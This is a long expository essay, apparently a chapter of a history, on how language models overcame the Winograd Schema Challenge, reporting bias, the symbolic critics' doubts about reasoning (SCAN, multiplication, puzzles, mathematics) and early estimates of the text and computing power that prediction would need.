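The designers also tried to avoid word associations that would give away the answer. In one sentence, a racecar passed a school bus because "it was going so fast". They rejected it because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together, and preferred a delivery truck. They called a good question "Google-proof", meaning that access to a large collection of text would probably not help much in answering it. One question asks who "they" are when town councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" either feared or advocated violence. Levesque and colleagues thought it "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of those two words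 could reveal the answer.

They believed a program would be most likely to pass if it had explicit knowledge of space, time, emotions and other everyday subjects, along with procedures for reasoning with that knowledge. But they didn't rule out statistical methods, writing "so be it" if those worked better.

### From 58% to near-human scores

The only Winograd Schema Challenge contest took place in 2016. Its first round had 60 pronoun questions, which the organisers intended as preparation for the paired sentences. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that the best of six systems got 58% and the others did no better than chance. Most of the others relied on hand-coded knowledge that covered only the examples the organisers had already published. According to the organisers' web page, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, nobody won a prize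 and the second round never took place.

Language models then improved quickly on the original set of 273 questions. The usual method is to replace the pronoun with each noun in turn and choose the version to which the model assigns the higher probability. WinoGrande, in the table, is a much larger set of similar questions collected from paid online workers.

| System | Extra training on such questions? | Original set | WinoGrande |
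|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent language models (2018) | No | 63.7% | – |
| GPT-2 (2019) | No | 70.7% | – |
| RoBERTa (2019) | Yes | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| GPT-3 (2020) | No | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | No, but five examples in the prompt | – | 87.5% |
| People | – | About 92% | 94% |

The human score for the original set comes from a study of 143 of its questions. In another study, people scored 86.5%, which Kocijan and colleagues consider anomalously low.

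Hand-coded systems struggled mainly to get the right knowledge. Kocijan and colleagues describe one reasoning program that solved 84.2% of the questions when a person supplied the background facts and translated the sentences into logic, but fewer than half when software did the translation.

### Flawed questions and leaked answers

Some of the questions were easier than their designers intended. In one, a tree falls through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People often repair roofs and seldom repair trees, so word associations are enough to work out what "it" refers to. Another group of researchers found 37 questions of this kind, about 14% of the set.

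Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, looked for less obvious clues by deleting both nouns. The trophy sentence became "doesn't fit into because it is too large", which left a question no person could answer. A version of RoBERTa trained on WinoGrande still got both questions in a pair right 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On the normal questions, it scored 90% when each question counted separately and 79% when it had to get both questions in a pair right to earn credit.

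Elazar and colleagues also tested six models without any extra training, including versions of BERT and RoBERTa. These models learn by filling in missing words, and all were smaller than GPT-2. On WinoGrande, none got both halves of a pair right more than 21% of the time, which is below chance. They concluded that most of the apparent progress had come from training on similar questions.

That conclusion does not hold for GPT-3, which had no such training. It scored 88.3% on the original set, and would still score at least about 76% under the stricter scoring, because each wrong answer can make only one pair count as wrong.

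Another reason for Elazar and colleagues to be cautious about GPT-3 was that its training data included some of the questions. GPT-3's developers had found 132 of them there, in a different format, but reported a score only 2.6% lower on the questions that did not overlap. GPT-2's developers found only one question in their training data with text that gave away the answer. Leaks therefore explain little of either model's improvement over the 2016 systems. Nobody outside OpenAI can check GPT-4 the same way, because the company hasn't published its training data.

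Davis and Morgenstern, who had helped design the challenge, later wrote an account of its defeat with Kocijan and others. Unlike many of Tetlock's experts, they admitted plainly that their prediction had failed and that it had been a mistake to assume a program needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. But they concluded that the test had never adequately measured common sense, and they saw little evidence that language models could consistently use common sense when reasoning.

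The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis about this in an email in February 2011. He expected engineers to find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for this one type of question without making progress on understanding. He was right that systems would pass the test without settling the larger question. His description fits systems trained specifically for the test much better than it fits GPT-3, which learned to do many other things at the same time.

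### Do language models inherit the bias?

The Winograd questions test everyday knowledge in general. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested the 2013 argument more directly. They used published statistics to estimate how often people do things such as blink, eat and die. They compared these estimates with word counts from web text and with the scores that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 gave to verbs after phrases like "The person is".

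The word counts scored 2.94 on a measure where zero is a perfect match with reality, while RoBERTa scored 3.08 and BERT and GPT-2 each scored 3.77. The models did better than the word counts on some common actions, including blinking and eating, but they exaggerated the frequency of rare events such as dying even more than the text did.

This supports the third step of the argument, but the test has a weakness. A model that has learned to continue text should predict "killed" after "The person is", because people write that. Its prediction is about what someone would write, and may differ from its answer if asked how often people die. Using probabilities to judge what can happen has a similar problem. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that language models' predictions do not reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones.

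Colours make a better test, because researchers can ask a model directly what colour is typical. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more common than "yellow banana", since writers have little reason to mention that a banana is yellow. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that language models' colour associations matched such text more closely than they matched human perception. For objects with one typical colour, the models exaggerated the bias in the text by about 5%.

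Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the test with much larger models. They gave each model a sentence of the form "It is known that most bananas have the color" and compared the probabilities of 11 colours. For the 198 objects with one typical colour, the results were:

| Predictor | Correct colour |
|---|---|
| Word counts from books | 43.9% |
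| GPT-2 | 40.4% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters | 53.5% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 82.3% |
| PaLM (Google), 540 billion parameters | 80.8% |

The GPT-3 and PaLM scores are for prompts with five worked examples. Without any examples, the largest GPT-3 model still scored 71.2%. GPT-2's score comes from the earlier study, which tried ten wordings and used the best result for each object, and this gives GPT-2 an advantage in the comparison. Liu and colleagues examined ten of PaLM's errors and found only one clear mistake, calling picnic baskets red. Most of the others involved ambiguous questions.

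Across all 521 objects, GPT-3's agreement with people kept rising as the model grew, while its agreement with the word-pair counts rose at first and then levelled off. If the large models were only copying those counts, their agreement with them should have kept rising too. For this kind of knowledge, the models became less biased as they got better at predicting text.

Colours are a simple case, and other properties may be harder. *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions* (Weir, Poliak and Van Durme, 2020) tested what models associate with everyday concepts. According to Shwartz and Choi, the models did better on facts like a bear being an animal than on sensory properties, which writers mention less often.

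### Captions leave things out too

Images can show what text leaves out, such as the colour of a banana. But many vision-language models learn from photographs with captions, and the people who write captions also leave things out. For example, a sports fan is more likely to caption a photo "at the game today!" than to say how many people are in it.

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, searched the captions used to train several such models. In LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned images, they estimated that only 0.1% of captions described where one thing was relative to another. About 0.2% described order in time, 0.1% mentioned something absent, and 1.7% gave a count. On tests of these four skills, openly available models scored on average 54 percentage points below people, unless developers had specifically trained them on suitable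 data.

More data and larger models did not close the gap, unlike in the colour tests. One reason is that colours are easier to learn from a few examples. Black shoes and a black horse are about the same colour, but a scene "before a game" looks nothing like one "before an exam". Captions are also much narrower than the text used to train GPT-3, which included whole books and encyclopedia articles.

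Kamath and colleagues found that when developers had asked people for more detailed descriptions of the same photographs, the captions mentioned counts and positions two to three times as often. Further training on such captions improved the models. Reporting bias is therefore still a problem for some kinds of training data, but developers can reduce it by asking people to state what they would normally leave out.

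### Where the missing knowledge came from

There are at least three possible explanations for the success of large text models, and more than one may be right.

**People had written the facts down.** Gordon and Van Durme showed that ordinary facts make up a small share of what people write, but a small share of a trillion words can still be a lot of text. Even the gallbladder had more than 17,000 mentions. Textbooks, dictionaries and children's books also explain things that adults rarely tell each other. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that large models might have memorised longer passages that state an object's colour, which counts of two- and three-word phrases would miss.

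**The models may have inferred the facts from indirect evidence.** Gordon and Van Durme had noticed how much people reveal without stating it. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often do. They suggested that programs could look for such sentences. A language model doesn't need to search for them, because learning what is normal helps it predict what people will write. The colour results fit this explanation, but researchers would have to search the models' training text for direct statements of the same facts to distinguish inference from memorisation.

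GPT-3 got 88.3% on the Winograd questions before OpenAI had given it any post-training, so that score can't be explained by facts taught in post-training. Kamath and colleagues write that large collections of common-sense statements overcame the problem of missing common sense in text-only models, and these may have helped some models. But Elazar and colleagues found that smaller models needed a great many additional practice questions for small gains. They argued that there are too many everyday facts to teach this way, so a model has to get most of them elsewhere. It is harder to tell where GPT-4 and later models got these facts, because they have had much more post-training.

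In some recent failures of common sense, a model has learned the relevant fact but doesn't use it. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models on problems in which numbers or other details distract from a requirement of the task. For example, someone who wants to wash a car has to take it to the car wash, even if the car wash is a short walk away. The models often missed the requirement, and did so more often when the problem contained more distracting numbers. But in many of the cases the researchers examined further, a model could supply the relevant fact once they removed the misleading framing.

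## The symbolic critics on rules and reasoning

In the car wash problems, models often had the fact they needed but didn't apply it. Since the 1980s, several cognitive scientists had argued that neural networks would be bad at applying what they learn, because they lack symbols and rules. A person who knows a rule can apply it to unfamiliar cases, but these critics thought a network would do well only on cases close to its training examples.

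### The systematicity argument

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) argued in four steps against connectionism, the theory that the mind is a network of simple units.

1. Nobody who speaks English natively can say that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity. Grammar explains it, because both sentences consist of the same parts in a different order.
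2. Thought is systematic too. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can think that the girl loves John.
3. Thoughts must therefore also consist of reusable parts in a structure, like the words in a sentence.
4. The units in a connectionist network have no such structure. A unit that stands for "John loves the girl" has no part in common with one that stands for "the girl loves John", so a network could have the first without the second.

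Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network might behave systematically, but that nothing about networks guarantees it. A network could infer that John went to the store from a sentence that names him among two or four people who went there, but not from one that names him among three. They said that real minds don't have gaps like this.

Fodor and Pylyshyn had no objection to a network that contained structured symbols, but said it would only be the hardware for a symbolic mind, as a computer's circuits are for a program. *Systematicity redux* describes this as a dilemma: a connectionist theory either fails to explain systematicity or explains it by implementing symbols, in which case it is not an alternative to them.

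The dilemma makes the argument hard to test on machines, because its defenders can say that any successful network must be implementing symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn came closer to making a forecast when they suggested that networks might be good at statistical inference, but doubted that much thinking consists of it.

The symbolic critics also pointed out that an idealised computer can get more memory without any change to its program, while adding units to a network changes the network itself. The GPT models partly avoid this problem because they can write intermediate results into their context and read them back without new connections, though the context has a maximum length.

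### Marcus on extending rules to new cases

In 1997 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus trained small networks to output the same number they were given, written in binary with one unit for each digit. He trained them only on even numbers. They could then copy some new even numbers but no odd ones. Given 15, for example, they output 14. The unit for the last digit had been off in every training example, so the networks had learned to leave it off. A person would probably have noticed that the output always equals the input and applied that rule to any number.

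Marcus developed the argument in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. He thought people reason with variables, as in algebra, and can put anything in a variable's place. He and his colleagues had found that seven-month-old infants could learn an abstract pattern from two minutes of examples and extend it to new words. He also conjectured that recurrent networks like Elman's would have trouble extending nested sentence structures to unfamiliar sentences.

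His paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, published in January 2018, summarises the position about a year before GPT-2. It lists ten weaknesses of deep learning (training neural networks with many layers), including that the networks need too much data, cope badly with small changes to a task, and can't draw open-ended conclusions from what they read. Marcus traced many of these weaknesses to the problem in his 1997 experiment, that networks can fill in gaps between their training examples but can't go beyond them. He did not want to abandon deep learning, but he thought it could lead to general intelligence only in combination with other methods, such as symbolic programs for inference and abstraction.

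Marcus also discussed a proposal by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and others to train networks to predict the next frame of a video, which requires no labels. He called such approaches useful, but said they would still produce "data hungry systems that lack explicit variables", and he saw no progress in them towards open-ended inference.

Some of these judgements soon proved wrong. Marcus defined a "schmister" as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21, and said that deep learning had no mechanism for learning a concept from such a definition. In 2020 GPT-3 could use an invented word in a sentence after a single definition. Marcus also wrote that deep learning had "little to offer" on common-sense problems, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-3's score on the Winograd questions. He was right that networks needed far more data than people do, and the GPT models used even more.

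### SCAN

Marcus's best recent evidence came from SCAN, a test in which networks had to translate simple commands into actions (Lake and Baroni, *Generalization without Systematicity*, 2017). The correct answer to "jump opposite left and walk thrice" is to turn left twice, jump once and walk three times. SCAN's 20,910 commands use only 13 words, so anyone who understood the words and how they combine could follow all of them.

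Lake and Baroni trained 180 versions of recurrent networks from scratch on part of the set and tested them on the rest. They divided the commands in several ways:

| Commands in the test | Best average score |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of the set | 99.8% |
| Commands that need more actions than any in training | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" only by itself | 90.3% |
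| Combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" only by itself | 1.2% |

The version that did best overall scored only 0.08% on the "jump" test. Its training data included "run", "run twice" and "jump", but it couldn't carry out "jump twice". The "turn left" test was much easier because the training data also included commands like "walk left", which combine a left turn with other actions. Elman's network had placed the invented word "zog" correctly after processing it in full sentences. Lake and Baroni's networks had processed "jump" only in isolation, and didn't represent it as similar to "run" or "walk".

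The networks improved with more examples. After training on 32 combinations with "jump", one network got 88.4% of the remaining combinations right. Lake and Baroni concluded that networks can generalise well, but not in the all-or-nothing way of someone who has learned a rule. They also concluded that this may be one reason networks need so much data.

Other researchers questioned the test. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) pointed out that about 80% of the longer commands used a pattern missing from the training set, such as "walk around left thrice". *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) presented a redesigned network that did substantially better than earlier recurrent networks. The failure on "jump" was therefore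 not a limit on all neural networks, although this solution required people to build in some of the right structure.

### How prompted language models solved SCAN

Language models solved SCAN in 2022 without any training on it. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) prompted code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, to work in two stages.

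1. The first prompt contained eight examples of how to break a long command into shorter ones. According to *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022), "look around right thrice and walk twice" becomes "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice".
2. The second prompt contained 14 examples of how to translate commands into actions. The model translated the short commands in order, and each answer went into the prompt for the next one.

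The model got 99.7% of the long commands right and did about as well on the other versions of the test. When it wrote out its reasoning without first breaking up the command, it scored 16.2%. The model wrote repeated actions in a shorthand, such as "LOOK" * 2, which a small program then expanded. Zhou and colleagues found that the model could also expand the shorthand itself almost perfectly.

This is strong evidence that a network trained on text can apply rules to new combinations, and from far fewer examples than the roughly 17,000 Lake and Baroni's networks had for the same test. But people chose the 14 translation examples to cover every meaning of SCAN's words, and showed the model how to divide the commands. GPT-3 also already knew the English word "jump", unlike a learner who has met the word only once. The model could follow a systematic method, but the experiment doesn't show that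 it would have found one without help.

### Multiplication and long chains of steps

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, tested language models on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. All three can require many steps that depend on earlier ones. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers grew.

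The team then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect at problems of the sizes it had trained on, but still failed on larger ones. The same happened when the team trained it on step-by-step solutions.

Some wrong answers were partly right. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can learn to get it right without doing the rest of the calculation. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models mostly matched pieces of a problem to similar pieces from their training and did not learn a general method. They also argued that small errors add up. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake.

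### The 2025 dispute over puzzles

By 2025 developers were also using rewards to train "reasoning models", which write out long chains of working before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested several of these models on puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

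The reasoning models did better than ordinary models on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both kinds scored almost zero on harder ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but began to fail at about eight disks, which takes 255. As the puzzles got close to the difficulty at which the models failed, the models wrote out less reasoning, even though they had room for more. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

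In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiment's design. Some versions of another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river, had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives a rule confirming that six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three. Lawsen also noted that models sometimes stopped listing moves because the list was getting long. When he asked several models for a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

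Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles, but they explain only part of the results. Claude also failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. By Lawsen's own corrected estimate, the models had room to list the moves for 12 or 13 disks, well beyond the point where most models failed. Writing a program for a famous puzzle is also a different skill from carrying out its steps, because a model may have seen such programs in training and the computer carries out the steps.

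*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) showed how to keep errors from building up. It gave each step of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle to a separate language-model agent, discarded answers that showed signs of trouble, and kept sampling until one answer led by a set number of votes. The system completed more than a million steps without a mistake.

Voting can make errors very rare. Suppose each vote is right 99% of the time, all wrong votes go to the same answer, and an answer needs a lead of four votes to win. If errors are independent, the wrong answer wins about once in 96 million steps, so the chance of any mistake in a million steps is only about 1%. Dziri and colleagues' argument about errors therefore applies to a model that works alone and never checks its steps, but not to every system built from such models. Here, however, people designed the system that divided the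 task.

### Mathematics in 2026

Research mathematics is a much harder test, because a proof may need a long chain of steps and one bad step can ruin it. In September 2025 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought AI could help a stuck researcher but almost certainly couldn't write a whole paper correctly (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to The Algorithmic Bridge, the mathematician Daniel Litt thought in January 2026 that models could solve problems at about contest level. The Algorithmic Bridge called this view obsolete by May.

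On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among n points in a plane. Quanta Magazine called this the first historically significant proof by an AI model, and innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

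Aaronson noted in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that an internal OpenAI model solved ten more significant open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science in the summer. Mowshowitz lists several of them in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. One result gives the largest possible volume, in every dimension, of a convex shape whose centre of mass is the only grid point inside it. Another concerns games between two players who share quantum states. Yuen (2026) writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he spent a couple of years on that problem as a graduate student. The model also failed on other major problems.

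Nobody had published the solutions, so these results refute the view that neural networks can only match patterns close to their training examples. The results don't show that the models reason reliably on every task, since a system can prove a new theorem and still misunderstand a question about a car wash.

### Prediction, networks and hybrid systems

The symbolic critics claimed that neural networks would not reason, and the mathematical results are strong evidence against this. They separately claimed that prediction alone would not produce reasoning, which is harder to judge because the systems that proved theorems had more than predictive training.

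Shojaee and colleagues provide some evidence on the second claim. They compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, letting both generate the same total amount of text over several attempts. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the two kinds were about equally likely to solve a problem at least once, which suggests that the ordinary models already had much of the ability. But the reasoning models did better on newer contest problems and on puzzles of medium difficulty, so the extra training seems to have added something, at least in reliability. The comparison does not isolate the effect of prediction, because the ordinary models had also had some post-training.

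Critics can reply that the recent successes support their case for hybrid systems. Many current systems run code, use proof checkers (programs that verify every step of a formal proof) and learn from rewards. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, explains companies' interest in similar terms. He says in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that people are recognising that general intelligence requires both the insights of machine learning and the precision of mathematics.

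The reply is right about exact calculation and checking. A ten-line program will solve the Tower of Hanoi more reliably than a language model that lists the moves. Dziri and colleagues had recommended combining language models with other components, and Marcus deserves credit for arguing for such combinations in 2018, when they were less popular.

Marcus's account of what each part would do has held up less well. He expected deep learning to handle perception and symbolic programs to handle inference and abstraction. In today's systems, the network usually chooses the approach, writes the program and interprets the result, while the symbolic software carries out or checks the steps. Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the model behind the May proof as a general-purpose reasoning model, not a system designed for mathematics.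 Such a model may still use tools, but nobody had to build a separate reasoning engine for mathematics.

Reward training also gives little support to the hybrid view, because it adjusts the parameters of the same neural network and adds no symbols or explicit variables. It is better evidence that training on prediction needed a supplement than that neural networks needed one. If "hybrid" covers any network that can use a calculator, the claim that general intelligence needs a hybrid becomes almost impossible to refute, since people use calculators too.

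## How much text a predictor was expected to need

Critics like Gary Marcus complained that neural networks needed too much data, but before 2018 few supporters of prediction estimated how much text a machine would need. Those who came closest to doing so based their figures on people.

### Figures based on people

Turing (1950) introduced the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation, and considered how much storage the machine would need. Estimates of the brain's storage ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, but Turing thought that most of this held visual impressions. He thought 10⁹ would be enough for the game, at least against a blind opponent, and put the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at twice that amount.

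Turing estimated how much memory a machine would need, not how much training data. But he also suggested writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it, and he assumed "as a first approximation" that the education would take about as much work as a child's. He realised that rewards and punishments alone would teach slowly, because each conveys so little information. He proposed also giving the machine instructions in a language, but he did not propose training it to predict text.

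In 1986 Thomas Landauer, who later helped develop latent semantic analysis, estimated how much people remember. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes his method. Landauer collected experiments in which people studied text, pictures or music and took a test minutes or days later. He often compared their scores with those of people who had not studied the material, converted the difference into bits, and divided by the study time. The rate was about two bits per second for every kind of material.

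At that rate, someone awake for 16 hours a day would gain about 3 billion bits in 70 years. Merkle puts the total at somewhat over a billion, accurate to within about a factor of ten. He inferred that a machine with human abilities might need little more hardware than was available in 1988, if people knew how to organise it. Landauer's claim was narrower. He titled his 1988 reply to a critique *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*.

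A learner with a small memory may still need a lot of text. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimate that an English-speaking adult has learned about 12.5 million bits about the language. Nearly all of these bits encode word meanings, with 300 bits for each of 40,000 words. At Shannon's estimate of one bit per letter, 100 million words of English contain about 550 million bits, so a person may encounter more than 40 times as much information as they keep.

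The compression researcher Matt Mahoney, who argued that predicting text as well as a person would amount to solving AI, came closest to estimating how much text a predictor would need. In *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, Mahoney (2006) explained that his benchmark, which tests how well programs compress text, used a gigabyte of Wikipedia because he thought a person who spends several hours a day reading, writing, talking or listening processes about that much language in a lifetime. At one bit per character, that text would compress to 10⁹ bits, and he noted that Turing and Landauer had arrived at the same figure. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Turing was estimating a machine's storage and Landauer everything a person remembers, including pictures and music.

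Mahoney's figure of a gigabyte also seems too low for several hours of language a day. A gigabyte is roughly 180 million words. Over 80 years, that comes to about 6,200 words a day, or less than an hour of speech at 120 words a minute.

### Moore's 70 lifetimes

The speech researcher Roger Moore expected a speech recogniser to need much more than a lifetime of recorded speech to match a human listener. Moore (2003), in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, estimated that an 80-year-old has heard about 150,000 hours of speech, or around a billion words.

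In published results, the share of words that speech recognisers got wrong fell by about the same amount each time the training recordings doubled. One system had an error rate of 26.4% after 8 hours of training and 21.0% after 140, a fall of about 1.3 percentage points per doubling. At that rate, eliminating the remaining errors would take about 16 more doublings, or roughly 9 million hours of recordings. Moore's own estimates were 3 to 10 million hours from these results and 600,000 to 800,000 from another set, which together range from 4 to 70 human lifetimes.

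Moore concluded that collecting more data would not be a satisfactory solution, and that the field needed methods that learned more from the data it had. He was partly right. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser that came close to human accuracy on some recordings. It used a better method, a transformer instead of the older statistical method Moore had studied, but it also took 680,000 hours of audio to train. That is several lifetimes' worth, and within Moore's lower range.

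In the results Moore collected, more text also reduced one system's errors. With 135 hours of audio, the system got 37.4% of words wrong when its language model had trained on 1.8 million words, and 23.4% wrong when the model had trained on more than a billion.

### More text kept helping

In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill at Microsoft tested programs that chose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". Well-edited text already contains the right choice, so they could train on as much of it as they liked. Researchers at the time usually used a million words or fewer for such tasks. Banko and Brill used up to a billion, and accuracy was still rising at that size.

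In 2007 Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google trained n-gram models for machine translation on up to two trillion tokens, more than six times as much text as OpenAI later used to train GPT-3. The translations kept improving as the amount of text grew, but nobody built a general-purpose system from these models. The models counted sequences of up to five words, so they could not capture how an argument develops across a page, even when trained on two trillion tokens.

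Mahoney had objected to larger data sets for a similar reason. He thought a program with enough text could judge a sentence by counting how often it had appeared, without learning the grammar and meaning that let people judge new sentences, so he expected more data to lead to "inferior models". This was a reasonable worry about n-gram models, but the GPT models improved with more text because they could generalise from it.

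### How a power law works

In December 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu measured how the errors of neural networks fell with more data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In each field, the errors followed a power law over a wide range:

L = a / D^b

Here L is the loss, or error, D is the amount of training data, and a and b are constants found by experiment. Each doubling of the data reduces the error by the same proportion in a power law, rather than by the same amount as in Moore's straight line.

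Suppose a language model has a loss of 8 bits per word after training on a million words, and b is 0.07. Training on ten times as much data multiplies the loss by 10^−0.07, or about 0.85.

| Training words | Loss (bits per word) |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 8.0 |
| 10 million | 6.8 |
| 100 million | 5.8 |
| 1 billion | 4.9 |

The loss falls steadily as the data grows, but halving it takes about 20,000 times as much data when the exponent b is 0.07, and about seven times as much when b is 0.35. Hestness and colleagues found exponents across roughly this range, with language modelling near the low end. The loss on text must also level off eventually, because it cannot fall below the text's entropy.

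With a power law, a laboratory can train several small models, fit a curve to their results and estimate how well a larger one will perform. Hestness and colleagues suggested using such curves to set accuracy targets and plan data sets and computers. They did not extrapolate to general ability, and neither did Banko and Brill or Brants and colleagues. That would have required a formula relating a model's loss to what it can do, and nobody had one. Even in 2023, OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's loss and its success on some programming problems, but reported that other abilities remained hard to predict.

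### What the GPT models used

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text and GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, or about 225 billion words. It has not published a figure for GPT-4. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, according to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026).

| Learner | Words (approximate) | Compared with Mahoney's gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| A child up to age 13 | Under 100 million | About half |
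| A lifetime, according to Mahoney | 180 million | 1 |
| A lifetime of listening, according to Moore | 1 billion | 6 times |
| GPT-2 | 7 billion | 40 times |
| GPT-3 | 225 billion | 1,250 times |
| Llama 3 | 11 trillion | 60,000 times |

The GPT-2 figure is the size of its data set and does not count repeated passes. The GPT-3 figure counts everything the model processed, including repeated passes over some sources.

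Even the people who built language models underestimated how much text the models could use. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published power laws for language models and advised developers with more computing power to use most of it for larger models and to increase the data much less. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, with a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, a model of GPT-3's size would need 3.5 trillion tokens, more than ten times what GPT-3 was trained on.

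### Could a better learner manage with less?

A defender of the early figures could argue that they described an efficient learner, since people learn a language from under 100 million words and a machine with a good enough method should not need more. The annual BabyLM competition, which began in 2023, tests this by limiting entrants to 10 million or 100 million words of training text. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) bases these limits on evidence that children are exposed to 2 to 7 million words a year.

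The results on grammar are good. In the first year, the winning design did better on the competition's tests than Llama 2, a model trained on trillions of words. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the third year some models trained on 100 million words were comparable to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, a grammar test made of pairs of nearly identical sentences.

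The models did much worse on knowledge of the world. On EWoK, which asks a model to match situations with sensible descriptions, most scores were within a few points of 50%, the score expected from guessing. The models also scored below people on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, even with extra training on each task.

The BabyLM models also lacked robust in-context learning, the ability that made GPT-3 a general-purpose system. The organisers had hoped to use prompts instead of extra training on each task, but found that the models had too little data to develop this ability. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the internal mechanism behind it forms only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 10 to 20 times Mahoney's gigabyte. A better method might lower the threshold, but no BabyLM entrant had found one by then.

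Progress has also been uneven. In the 2025 BabyLM competition, none of the leading entries in the 100-million-word text track matched the best baseline, which used the previous year's winning design. The 2026 competition added a track covering English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). *Right Tool, Right Job* (around September 2026) gives 80.75% as the best English BLiMP score posted in that track so far, compared with 50% for guessing.

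The rules also give models some advantages over children. They limit the size of the data set, but a model may go through it repeatedly. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) explains that reading a thousand-word article ten times uses a thousand words of data but gives ten thousand words of exposure. A model can therefore process a billion words by going through a 100-million-word data set ten times.

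Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, object that a child hears each sentence only once and that entrants may choose their own text. Only about 19% of the 2024 winner's training data was transcribed speech. A third came from Cosmopedia, a collection of text written by a large language model, so the winner may have acquired some of what that larger model had learned. Bazin and colleagues conclude that models trained on child-sized data still generally score below human level on grammar tests, and that making the text more like what children hear has mixed effects.

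Children have some advantages too. They learn language while watching, touching and talking to people, and they are born with brains shaped by evolution. But adding images has not yet closed the gap for BabyLM models. The only entry in the 2025 image track scored below the organisers' baselines, although the way the organisers supplied the images may partly explain the low score.

The defence therefore holds fairly well for grammar but poorly for general ability. People need no more than a lifetime of language, so the early figures may one day be right for some machine, but that would be a new forecast. Mahoney's figure of a gigabyte was about a thousand times too small for the predictors that first became general-purpose systems.

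### Was computing power the larger omission?

By 2007 Google had more than enough text to train GPT-3, but nobody had enough computing power. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, needed about 3 × 10²³ operations. A 2006 home computer doing ten billion operations a second would have taken a million years.

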